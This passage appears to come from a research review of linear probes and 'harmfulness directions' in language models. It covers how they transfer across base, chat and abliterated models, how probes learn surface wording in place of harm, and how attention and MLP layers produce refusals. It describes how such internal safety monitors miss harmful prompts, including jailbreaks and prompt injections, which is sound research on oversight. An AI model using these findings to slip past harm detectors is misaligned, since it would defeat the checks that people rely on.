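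That advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-refusal, where the same probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, so they partly detect the appearance of harm.

### The Gemma-3 exception

If instruction tuning did not move the harmfulness signal, a direction fitted on a base model would also work on the instruction-tuned model built from it. Llorente-Saguer applied each base model's difference-of-means direction to its instruction-tuned version. The figures in brackets are for the instruction-tuned model's own direction at the same layer.

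| Family | Angle between the two directions | AUROC with the base direction | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.973 (0.975) | 60% (64%) |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.988 (0.987) | 82% (82%) |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.978 (0.988) | 75% (83%) |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.922 (0.979) | 18% (75%) |

In three families, the base direction still works well. In Gemma-3, it detects fewer than one in five harmful prompts at the strict threshold, and it does even worse on the abliterated model. The chat model's own direction works, so its activations separate harmful from harmless prompts, but in a different direction from the base model's. Llorente-Saguer does not settle the cause.

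The angle by which further training rotates a model's harmfulness direction is a poor guide to how much worse a transferred detector will perform. If harmful and harmless prompts formed round clouds of the same size, rotating the direction by an angle θ would preserve a share cos θ of the separation between them. Tsatsos tested this on "distilled" models, which are base models trained further on reasoning text written by a stronger model. That training had rotated the direction by 30° to 35°, which should leave 82% to 86% of the separation, but the transferred probes kept 88% to 98%. On the instruction-tuned versions of the same models, AUROC changed by between −0.006 and +0.027. Distillation rotated most directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", by similar amounts, so the rotation is not specific to harmfulness.

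Tsatsos converts AUROC to separation with the formula √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. By that formula, Gemma-3's base direction keeps about 70% of the available separation, far more than the 29% expected from a 73° rotation. Losing the other 30% still greatly reduces the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

### Two directions from one layer

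Llorente-Saguer gave the four instruction-tuned models prompts in their chat templates and summarised the activations of one layer in two ways. One was max-pooling over the prompt's tokens, and the other was taking the hidden state at the final-token position, as Arditi and colleagues did to obtain the refusal direction. Within each model, the two resulting directions were 73° apart on average, the same angle as in the previous comparison. A random direction was 88° from the harmfulness direction, so the two directions are slightly similar.

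Both directions detect harmful prompts almost perfectly. The max-pooled direction had an average AUROC of 0.990 on max-pooled activations, and the final-token direction had 0.991 on final-token activations. Each also works on the other kind of activation, with an AUROC of 0.983 for the max-pooled direction and 0.940 for the final-token direction.

Two perpendicular directions can both separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. For example, if harmful prompts have higher values than harmless ones on two coordinates that vary independently, a score based on either coordinate alone separates the groups. A residual stream with a thousand or more coordinates can contain many such directions.

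Llorente-Saguer then removed the final-token direction w from the activations x,

x′ = x − (x · w)w

and fitted a new direction to what was left. On max-pooled activations the AUROC changed by no more than 0.02. On final-token activations it fell from about 0.99 to between 0.60 and 0.81. (The paper gives two values for Llama-3.2, 0.601 and 0.813, for what it describes as the same procedure, so the size of the drop is uncertain.) Llorente-Saguer concludes that each way of reading the activations concentrates the harmfulness signal along one direction, but that the direction is different for each.

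The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. Subtracting the difference of means gives the harmful and harmless activations in the fitting set the same average, and therefore the same average score along every remaining direction. This nearly guarantees a large drop, whether or not the model concentrates its information on harm. The max-pooled signal also survives largely because of the angle, since removing a direction 73° away leaves about 96% of a vector's length. Llorente-Saguer did not run the reverse test of removing the max-pooled direction and checking the final token.

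Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Death by a Thousand Directions* and got a different result. They trained probes on the attention outputs of Llama 3.1 8B, removed each probe's weight direction from the activations and trained a new probe. The new probes were also highly accurate. A probe's weights need not point along the difference of means, so removing their direction can leave much of that difference in place. The result suggests that information about harm is not confined to a single direction, even when the method of reading it stays the same.

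These findings undermine the idea of a single harmfulness direction. An experimenter finds a direction for one model, one choice of tokens, one layer and one set of prompts. The choice of layer alone can matter a lot. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that self-harm directions from neighbouring layers are closely aligned, with cosines of 0.76 to 0.92, while those from the first and last thirds of a network are only weakly aligned, with cosines of 0.14 to 0.38. In Llorente-Saguer's three Qwen2.5 models, the AUROC of the projection scores fell below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20, while a score based on the angle between the activation and a fitted direction stayed above 0.95 in the same layers.

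The choice of token also affects detection. On the four instruction-tuned models, the average detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate was 69% at the last token of the bare prompt, 81% with max-pooling and 91% at the last token of the chat template.

Steering experiments don't identify a unique direction either. According to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), many geometrically different directions change a model's behaviour in the same way, at least for the two models and five traits tested. So even if adding a direction makes a model treat a cake as dangerous, the model's own representation of harm may lie partly along other directions. Llorente-Saguer's measurements also leave open whether the two pooling methods capture different aspects of one feature or two separate features, such as harmfulness and refusal.

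### When the directions form

OLMo-3 is useful for studying training because its developer publishes intermediate versions of the model. Maruyama and Pace used seven categories of harm from the BeaverTails dataset, with Alpaca as the harmless contrast. They took every direction from layer 15.

The researchers first tried to remove the misleading AUROC of 0.9 in the untrained network. When they had a language model reword the test prompts, the early AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories but stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy. The cleanest test paired harmful prompts with harmless versions that had the same sentence structure. On these pairs, the untrained network was near chance, and AUROC rose roughly steadily with training. The low starting point and steady rise are better evidence that the model learns something about harm than any single high score from a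 fully trained model.

The cosines between each category's direction and a general harm direction changed sharply in roughly the first thousand training steps and then stayed fairly stable. But directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked poorly on chat-trained versions of the model. Directions from about step 80,000 onwards worked on both later base versions and chat versions.

Steering experiments gave a similar timeline. Maruyama and Pace added directions from six stages of training to the finished chat model, which refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless questions. The earliest directions produced incoherent text or had no reliable effect. Adding directions from around step 100,000 onward raised refusals predictably, and directions from after chat training had a much stronger effect. Subtracting a direction lowered refusals only slightly, which suggests that the harmfulness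 signal is only one of several causes of refusal.

The directions changed most during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of chat training, in which the model learns from example conversations. Reblitz-Richardson measured a similar shift in the same model's moral directions. By step 1,000, these already had a cosine of 0.87 with those at the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40°, and later stages of training left them there. The rotations in Llama-3.2 and in Tsatsos's models were close to this, so Gemma-3's 73° looks unusual.

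Chat training in OLMo-3 keeps the base model's moral directions but rotates them, while it mostly creates the refusal direction anew. Reblitz-Richardson computed a direction in the base model from the same prompts that define refusal in the chat model, and its cosine with the chat model's refusal direction was only 0.155. This was about twice what chance would produce, and it did not grow over the late stages of pretraining that Reblitz-Richardson checked.

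Smaller models may develop similarly. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) finds that in OLMo-2 1B, the angles between directions for different moral concerns reach their general arrangement within 2,000 to 5,000 training steps, while probe accuracy continues to rise.

### How kinds of harm relate

Maruyama and Pace found that violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drug abuse have similar directions. Those for discrimination and hate speech differ somewhat from this group, and privacy violations are the clearest outlier. Fine-tuning moved privacy and hate speech closer to the general harm direction, but all seven directions remained distinct.

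Shah and colleagues found much more overlap in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained 55 probes for narrower kinds of harm, such as employment scams and racial hate, and in all but one layer a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the probes' weights. They had only ten prompts for each category.

Both studies may overstate how much the categories have in common. Maruyama and Pace measured every category against the same pool of Alpaca prompts, and Shah and colleagues also used Alpaca as their harmless baseline. Directions measured from the average Alpaca prompt will all share a component that reflects whatever distinguishes Alpaca from the harmful prompts. The arrangement of the seven OLMo categories was also partly visible before training, when it could only have come from the words and format of the prompts.

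Shah and colleagues also found that steering along the dominant direction affected the model's behaviour more than removing all 55 directions. Removing them from five layers barely changed the share of safe replies to JailbreakBench requests, which went from 89% to 91%. Steering cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 94% to 50%.

### Small models and clean prompts

Most of Llorente-Saguer's evidence comes from models with about a billion parameters, far fewer than the models people use every day. An extension to Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters gave AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, and Tsatsos's results cover models of up to 32 billion. Neither study covers large commercial models. All the abliterated models also came from one publisher and were made with one editing method, so the results may not hold for models that lost their refusals through fine-tuning.

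The prompts were single messages in plain English. Llorente-Saguer did not test adversarial suffixes, attacks spread over several messages, or requests in unusual styles, and says the method is most likely to fail on these.

The restriction to English may be the easiest limitation to overcome. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) takes harmfulness directions from widely used languages and calibrates them with a few labelled prompts in a language with little training data. In all three models tested, a set of ten such directions did better than random directions calibrated on the same prompts.

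## Probes that learned surface patterns instead of harm

The directions that Llorente-Saguer fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca also worked on HarmBench and JailbreakBench. But in *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) report that their probes were almost perfect on prompts from familiar sources and missed most of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench. They concluded that the probes had learned sentence patterns and alarming words instead of harm.

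### Near-perfect scores that did not carry over

Wang and colleagues studied seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained probes on the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each prompt. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that sets its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from either ForbiddenQuestions or BeaverTailsEval, so there were two probes per model and fourteen in all.

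The probes were 98.8% to 100% accurate on prompts held out from the same collections. Wang and colleagues then tested them on three new collections. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, and the probes detected 0% to 30.5% of those in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench. Dolly contains only harmless instructions and questions, and the probes flagged 4.8% to 20.8% of them.

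A low detection rate doesn't necessarily mean that a probe ranks prompts badly. If all new prompts score lower than the training prompts did, a probe can miss every harmful one while still ranking them above the harmless ones. Lowering the threshold would then solve the problem. For many of these probes, the false alarms on Dolly make that explanation unlikely:

| Model | Source of harmful training prompts | Harmless Dolly prompts flagged | HarmBench prompts flagged | AdvBench prompts flagged |
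|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | BeaverTailsEval | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.1% |

Nine of the fourteen probes flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones, and five did the same with AdvBench. At their learned thresholds, these probes did worse than random guessing, which would flag about the same share of every collection.

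Wang and colleagues got similar results when they tried hidden states from the first, middle and last layers of three models. Detection on AdvBench stayed between 23% and 46%. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, already reached 94% to 98% on familiar prompts. Base models did about as well as their chat versions, so safety training didn't cause or fix the problem.

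### Word counts, rewritten prompts and alarming words

Wang and colleagues then ran three experiments to test what the probes had learned. In the first, they trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count the words and short phrases in a prompt and use no activations. These classifiers were between 84% and 100% accurate on familiar data, and usually above 95%. A probe's 99% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it detects harm, because word counts can do nearly as well on the same prompts. However, this result doesn't show that the probes relied on words, since two classifiers can reach the same score using different information.

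Wang and colleagues next had OpenAI's GPT-4o replace the dangerous parts of harmful prompts with harmless words while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original harmful prompts and ordinary harmless ones, then tested the probes on the rewritten prompts.

The scoring of this test is easy to misread. The rewritten prompts are harmless, so "harmless" is the correct label. Accuracy was between 8% and 37%, which means that the probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. (In one caption, Wang and colleagues describe the probes as highly accurate on the rewritten prompts, which would be true only if "malicious" were the correct label.)

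GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, changing their phrasing and sentence structure but not their meaning. The probes correctly labelled 83% to 100% of the reworded prompts as harmless. Since the content was harmless both times, the improvement must have come from the new wording.

This is good evidence that wording strongly affects the probes, but the experiment's design makes the effect hard to interpret. The reported percentages fit test sets of 500 AdvBench prompts and 200 HarmBench prompts, so Wang and colleagues appear to have rewritten whole collections, including the prompts used for training. Most of the rewritten prompts would then be near-copies of prompts the probe had learned to flag. A probe might do better on harmless prompts that shared only their grammatical form with the harmful ones.

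The experiment also lacks a comparison with reworded harmful prompts. A probe that classified all unfamiliar wording as harmless would score 100% on the reworded harmless prompts but miss every reworded harmful one. The results for harmless prompts alone therefore don't show whether the probe detects harm once the misleading wording is gone.

The last experiment used the safe half of XSTest, which includes the question about killing a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to trigger words such as "kill". That is plausible, but most XSTest prompts are also questions, and a probe that had learned to associate questions with harm would flag many of them even without trigger words.

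### A confound that reverses between collections

A confound is a property that varies with the one an experimenter wants to measure. If the harmful training prompts were mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly commands, a probe could learn to detect questions. It would then do badly on AdvBench, where every harmful prompt is a command.

The training collections seem to fit this description. The documentation for PyRIT, a Microsoft toolkit for testing AI systems, describes the forbidden question set as 390 questions, 30 for each of 13 prohibited subjects. *BeaverTails* (2023) introduces a question-answering dataset, so BeaverTailsEval probably consists largely of questions too. Alpaca is mostly commands. *COSMIC* (2025), a paper on finding refusal directions, prints five sample prompts from Alpaca, and four are commands, such as "Give 3 examples of animals with hollow bones." The paper's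 five harmful samples, from AdvBench, HarmBench and similar collections, are all commands too.

A made-up example shows how such a probe could go wrong. Suppose each hidden state has two coordinates, one for how harmful the request is and one for how much it resembles a question. The harmful training prompts are questions with a mean of (3, 5), and the harmless ones are commands with a mean of (1, 1). The difference of means is (2, 4), so the probe computes

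score = 2 × harm + 4 × question form

The midpoint between the means is (2, 3), which scores 16, so 16 is the threshold. A linear support vector machine trained on only the two means would draw the same boundary. The training groups differ by 2 in harm but by 4 in question form, so the probe gives question form twice as much weight as harm.

| Prompt | Position | Score | Result with a threshold of 16 |
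|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question (training) | (3, 5) | 26 | Flagged |
| Harmless command (training) | (1, 1) | 6 | Passed |
| Harmful command (new) | (3, 1) | 10 | Passed |
| Harmless question (new) | (1, 5) | 22 | Flagged |

The probe classifies both training groups correctly but misclassifies both new groups. Because it scores the harmless question higher than the harmful command, its AUROC on the new prompts would be 0, and no threshold would classify both new groups correctly.

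The harm coordinate, however, is 3 for both kinds of harmful prompt and 1 for both kinds of harmless prompt, so a probe that used only this coordinate would make no mistakes. Better training data would be enough to produce such a probe. If the training set also included harmful commands and harmless questions in equal numbers, the means would be (3, 3) and (1, 3). Their difference would be (2, 0), so question form would not affect the score.

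In the example, the model represents harm well, and the probe fails only because of what it learned. In the real experiments, too, a failed probe shows only that one classifier, trained on one set of examples, learned a rule that doesn't generalise. The model's activations may still support a better rule.

It is less certain how far question form explains the results of Wang and colleagues. Dolly also contains many questions, including one about the difference between hardwood and softwood, yet the probes flagged at most 21% of its prompts. A probe that detected only questions would have flagged far more. The probes may have relied on a narrower pattern, such as questions asking how to do something, or on a combination of grammar and subject matter.

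The comparison between the two training collections is also inconclusive. In all seven models, probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged fewer HarmBench and AdvBench prompts than probes trained on BeaverTailsEval, and also fewer Dolly prompts. ForbiddenQuestions may be more consistently made up of questions, which would explain the lower detection on HarmBench and AdvBench. But given the Dolly result, the probes trained on it may simply have been less likely to flag anything unfamiliar.

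Question form also can't explain the false alarms on rewritten AdvBench prompts, because the original harmful prompts and most of the Alpaca prompts used as the harmless class were commands. The probes must have used some other feature, perhaps typical openings or particular words that survived the rewriting. Wang and colleagues conclude more broadly that probes can learn whatever happens to separate two collections, which fits the evidence better than any single shortcut.

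### What the failure says about the model

Wang and colleagues don't claim that the models fail to understand harm. They took three of the models whose hidden states had produced poor probes and asked them directly whether each prompt was malicious. The models were right on 96.5% to 99.8% of the prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, and on at least 99.8% of those from Alpaca and Dolly.

The comparison isn't an entirely fair test of the probes, because asking the model whether a request is harmful changes what it computes. The direct test shows that the model can make this judgement, but the model might do so only when asked. In that case, the hidden state at the end of the plain prompt would not contain the answer.

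Wang and colleagues also plotted hidden states along their main axes of variation. Harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites fell close together, which suggests that structure affects the hidden states more than harmfulness does. But a probe can use a direction that contributes little to the overall variation. In the twelve small models that Llorente-Saguer studied, the harmfulness direction was about 82° from the main axis of variation among harmless prompts, so a plot of the main axes could easily miss it.

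The form of the prompts helps reconcile the good transfer in those twelve models with Wang and colleagues' results. Llorente-Saguer trained on harmful commands from AdvBench and tested on collections that also consist largely of commands. If the direction had learned to link commands with harm, that would have helped it classify both the new prompts and XSTest's harmless questions correctly. Wang and colleagues trained on harmful questions and tested on harmful commands, so a learned link between questions and harm would have hurt their probes.

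A probe that responds partly to harm and partly to form would do well in one study and badly in the other, and neither result alone is enough to tell how much each part contributes. Experiments that keep the form similar across the two classes are more informative. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, where the form is similar, and they still beat a text-only classifier. Some of the remaining disagreement may also come from the choice of measure, because a threshold that no longer suits the new data affects accuracy but not AUROC.

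### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A practical response is to train a probe on many sources and always test it on one left out of training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this with about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, two of which were similar enough to merge for testing. Some datasets contained harmful requests or jailbreaks, while others contained prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model is processing, such as an email) or attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless sources included Dolly and a collection of emails from the energy company Enron.

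Standard five-fold cross-validation shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, then trains a probe on four and tests it on the fifth. Every dataset therefore appears in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing instead trains a probe on all the datasets except one and tests it on that one. With 17 datasets, this requires 17 probes.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with cross-validation and 0.912 when Fomin left out whole datasets. All four models showed a gap:

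| Model | AUROC with cross-validation | AUROC with each dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

A probe can score well in cross-validation by recognising where a prompt came from. For instance, every Enron email is labelled harmless, so a probe that recognises their style classifies them all correctly without detecting harm. Eleven of the 17 datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, and Fomin found that a linear classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the raw activations 89% of the time. Datasets containing both classes also had sizeable gaps, so the problem isn't limited to sources with a single label.

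Some of the fall in AUROC may come from how Fomin combined the results, rather than from the probes getting worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Fomin computed the overall AUROC by ranking prompts scored by 17 different probes against one another, and a score of 0.7 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.7 from another.

Detection rates varied widely across datasets and models. The Llama probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench prompts but only 42.8% of HarmBench prompts. On InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, the Llama probe detected 98.9% and the probe for the smallest Qwen model detected 0%.

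The AdvBench figure is far higher than the 15.2% and 41.7% that Wang and colleagues obtained with the same model. More varied training data probably explains much of the difference, although the studies also used different classifiers and tokens. Leaving out only AdvBench was also a weaker test because HarmBench, which contains similar requests, remained in the training data. When Fomin left out both, average detection across the two fell from 71% to 45%.

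Detection also depended on the token position, and no layer or position was best for every dataset. Fomin's main probe used the marker that closes the user's turn. Using the final token instead raised detection on HarmBench from 43% to 65% but lowered it from 71% to 29% on a set of malicious emails.

Fomin also looked for the shortcuts themselves, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that re-expresses each hidden state as a large set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Ideally each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. Fomin trained a classifier on these features and measured how much of each feature's weight survived when one dataset was missing from the training data:

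retention = smallest value, over all datasets left out, of (weight without that dataset ÷ weight with all datasets)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 when all datasets are present and 0.06 when one is missing. Its retention is 0.03, so nearly all of its apparent value came from that dataset. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts in Llama, and 22 of 50 were in Gemma.

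Removing the 14 shortcut features from Llama changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Another experiment removed the 16 directions that best identified the datasets from the raw activations. Accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The directions that reveal a prompt's source seem to overlap with those that help detect attacks.

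Fomin tried seven remedies, and the best one gained 0.7 points of accuracy, far short of closing the gap. Balanced training data removed the confound completely in the two-coordinate example, but real datasets differ in many ways at once, and a researcher may not know which differences to balance.

### Asking the model to classify the prompt

Models judge harm well when asked, so a probe might also do better on activations from just after such a question. David and Fomin (2026) tested this in *Prompted to Discriminate*, building on an earlier experiment by Tillman and Mossing with GPT-4o. They appended a short instruction to the user's message and trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the instruction's last token. The software discards the instruction before the model replies, so the user's answer doesn't change.

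The main instruction tells the model to begin its response by stating whether the input is malicious or benign. David and Fomin compared it with several alternatives of similar length. One asks the model to classify the input as "A" or "B" without explaining the labels. Another asks the model to read the message carefully, and a third adds an irrelevant fact about the ocean. David and Fomin tested each version on three models, leaving out one dataset at a time. They compared the malicious prompts in nine datasets with a shared pool of harmless ones.

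The table gives the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, compared with no added text:

| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Asking for a classification raised AUROC by up to about 4 points, and the meaningless labels worked about as well as the real ones. Most of the gain came from datasets where the original probe was weak. On HarmBench with Llama, AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.91 with the real labels and to 0.90 with "A" and "B". Qwen's AUROC was already high, so it had less room to improve.

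At a strict threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the real labels raised Llama's average detection rate by 19.6 points, while the meaningless labels "A" and "B" lowered it by 8.4. On HarmBench, the detection rate was 24% with no added text, 45% with the real labels and 4.5% with the meaningless ones. Gemma gained from both kinds of label but more from the real ones, and Qwen showed little difference. David and Fomin's finding that the two kinds of label work equally well therefore holds for the overall ranking of prompts, but not for detection at a threshold an operator might use.

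It is unclear why "A" and "B" help, since nothing in the instruction tells the model to judge harm. David and Fomin suggest that asking the model to classify might make many properties of the prompt easier to decode, or might bring out a distinction between safe and unsafe requests that the model already makes readily. They propose testing this by using the same instruction with a probe for something unrelated to safety, such as the type of task. If that probe also improved, the effect would not be specific to harm.

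With the real labels, the probe may also be partly detecting the answer the model is about to give, "malicious" or "benign". This would be useful in a detector, but it would provide little evidence of what the model represents when it reads a prompt without the added question.

David and Fomin argue that the result with "A" and "B" rules out trigger words as the source of the gain, because those labels contain no words associated with attacks. But the user's prompt may still contain such words, and the added instruction could make those easier to detect as well. They are more cautious about ruling out grammar and sentence patterns, and explicitly do not claim that the probe reads harmfulness. Both work for Zenity, a security vendor, so they have a professional interest in such detectors, although Fomin's earlier results were largely unfavourable to such detectors.

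## Attention exposes harmfulness and MLP layers write the refusal

Most of the probes described so far read the residual stream, but Weng and colleagues measured each attention and MLP update separately to find which carry information about harm and which push the model towards a refusal. They studied 18 pairs of models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The models have 1 to 27 billion parameters.

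The prompts were the matched pairs in JailbreakBench, 70 for training the probes and 30 for testing them. The two requests in a pair have similar sentence structures, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting grammar. But the training and test prompts come from the same collection, so the scores don't show how well the probes would work on other kinds of prompt.

### What an update contains and what it adds

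For each layer, Weng and colleagues trained one probe on the attention update and another on the MLP update. The AUROC of each probe shows how well that update separates harmful from harmless prompts by itself. They also trained probes on the residual stream just before and just after each update, and called the change in AUROC the separability gain:

gain from attention = AUROC(x + a) − AUROC(x)

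gain from the MLP = AUROC(x + a + m) − AUROC(x + a)

Here x is the hidden state entering the layer, a is the attention update and m is the MLP update. In a made-up example, each of these is a single number, and the MLP simply outputs half of the value it receives:

| Prompt | Stream before | Attention update | Stream after attention | MLP update | Stream after MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
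| Harmful 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Harmless 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Harmless 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both updates separate the classes perfectly. The attention update raises the stream's AUROC from 0.75 to 1, a gain of 0.25. The MLP update has a gain of zero because it repeats information already in the stream.

Real MLPs do more than halve a number, but they are similarly limited to transforming signals already present at their own token, as Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) point out in *From Detection to Refusal*. An MLP might still make information about harm easier for a linear probe to read.

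Attention updates had a higher average AUROC across layers than MLP updates in all 36 models, and the difference was largest in the early layers. Adding the early attention updates made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate in the residual stream. Adding MLP updates barely changed this separation or slightly reduced it, although the updates themselves carried information about harm.

The transformer's design partly explains this result, because only attention can bring information about the request to the final-token position. AUROC also cannot exceed 1, so later updates can raise it only slightly when the residual stream already separates the classes well.

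### Measuring refusal through the model's vocabulary

To choose its next token, a model converts the last layer's hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Weng and colleagues applied the same conversion to hidden states in earlier layers, as if the model had stopped there. They compared eight tokens typical of refusals, including "Sorry", "cannot" and "I", with eight typical of compliance, including "Sure", "Here" and "Step". The refusal evidence score of a hidden state h is

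RES(h) = log Σ exp(refusal logits) − log Σ exp(compliance logits)

This is the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' total probabilities. A score of zero means that the groups are equally likely. The refusal writing score of an update is the change it causes:

RWS = RES(after the update) − RES(before the update)

Suppose that on a harmful prompt, an MLP update raises the total probability of the refusal tokens from 10% to 40% and lowers that of the compliance tokens from 20% to 10%. The ratio of refusal to compliance rises eightfold, from 0.5 to 4, so the refusal writing score is log 8, about 2.08. If the same MLP only doubles the ratio on a harmless prompt, its score is log 2, about 0.69. The difference, 1.39, is the harm-selective part of the writing. Subtracting the harmless score matters because an MLP that favoured "Sorry" equally for every prompt would not be responding to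 harm.

### What post-training changes

Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model, did not systematically make harmfulness easier to decode from either kind of update. This agrees with Llorente-Saguer's finding that base models already separate harmful from harmless prompts.

Refusal writing changed much more. Summed over all layers, harm-selective writing by MLPs increased in all 18 pairs, while harm-selective writing by attention increased in 12. The MLP total was larger than the attention total in every instruction-tuned model. The MLPs' contributions also offset one another less, with the ratio of negative to positive contributions falling from 0.78 in the base models to 0.32 after post-training.

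To check whether these totals had grown only because the updates became larger, Weng and colleagues measured how strongly the updates favoured 16 other sets of tokens. Positive MLP writing towards refusal was about 1.1 times the typical amount for these control sets before post-training and 4.2 times afterwards, so the change was fairly specific to refusal words.

Post-training also appeared to move MLP writing towards the end of the network, but this shift is less well established than the increase in strength and may depend on the chat template. The last quarter of the layers contributed a median of 23% of the positive MLP writing in base models and 64% in instruction-tuned ones. The instruction-tuned models received prompts in their chat templates, while the base models received bare prompts. When Weng and colleagues gave both models in six pairs the same plain text, total MLP writing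 was still higher after post-training in all six, but the last quarter's share rose in only two. In Llama 3.1 8B, total writing rose from 1.1 to 6.2, while the last quarter's share fell from 25% to 23%.

The score can also miss an earlier layer's contribution to the refusal. That layer could add information about refusal in a form that does not yet correspond to words such as "Sorry". If a later MLP converted the information into those words, the score would attribute writing the refusal to the later layer.

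The choice of words mattered less. Weng and colleagues repeated the analysis on three models with their original word list and three alternatives, two of which they derived from the models' own replies. MLPs wrote more refusal than attention in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the exception, in Qwen3 8B, was a near tie. However, Chu and colleagues also identify attention heads that write refusal signals while a model is replying, so writing refusal isn't exclusive to MLPs.

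### Refusal in models that reason first

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its visible answer, so a refusal could become fixed at more than one point. Weng and colleagues tracked the harmfulness and refusal signals through the output of six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Harmfulness remained decodable throughout, although the probes' AUROC fell when the models began reasoning and recovered at the start of the answer.

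The MLP layers wrote refusal only weakly a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, but the median strength jumped to 16.8 at the position that predicts the answer's first word. With reasoning switched off, the median there was 13.9, so the jump does not depend on the model reasoning first.

The models may have made the decision earlier than this timing suggests. In the middle of a chain of thought, the next word is unlikely to be "Sorry" or "Sure" whether or not the model will eventually refuse, so a score built from such words may miss a refusal that is already settled.

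In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) directly tested how a model's reasoning affects whether it refuses. They had four models write five chains of thought for each prompt and then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed about refusal much more often than answers from different chains. In a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning was sometimes enough to determine whether the model refused. For a request about identity theft, the model complied almost fully when its reasoning began by "trying to figure out" how someone might commit the crime. It refused all 15 times when the reasoning began by noting that "someone is asking me" how to do it.

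The refusal signal can also disappear at the end of the reasoning. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal from the last layer's hidden states. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the probe's score stayed high through most of the reasoning and dropped sharply at the tokens that close it. Safer models, including a reasoning version of Qwen3, showed little or no drop. The probe's training examples of refusals came from AdvBench and those of ordinary answers from UltraChat, so the high score could partly reflect harmfulness rather than refusal. If so, the poorly aligned models still represent the request as harmful, but this does not lead them to refuse.

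Reading a single token during reasoning can also understate how much information is available. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used activations from seven reasoning models to predict whether the final response would be harmful. Probes on the last token had an average AUROC of 0.72, while probes that took the largest values across the prompt and reasoning reached 0.925. Some of that improvement may come from including the prompt. The dip in decodability that Weng and colleagues observed during reasoning may therefore partly reflect their use of single positions.

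### Replacing updates to test the link

The measurements so far show attention updates that carry information about harm and MLP updates that favour refusal words. They do not show that the first affects the second. To test this, Weng and colleagues ran a harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart through a model and saved the updates. They then made three comparisons for each pair:

1. They ran the harmless prompt normally.
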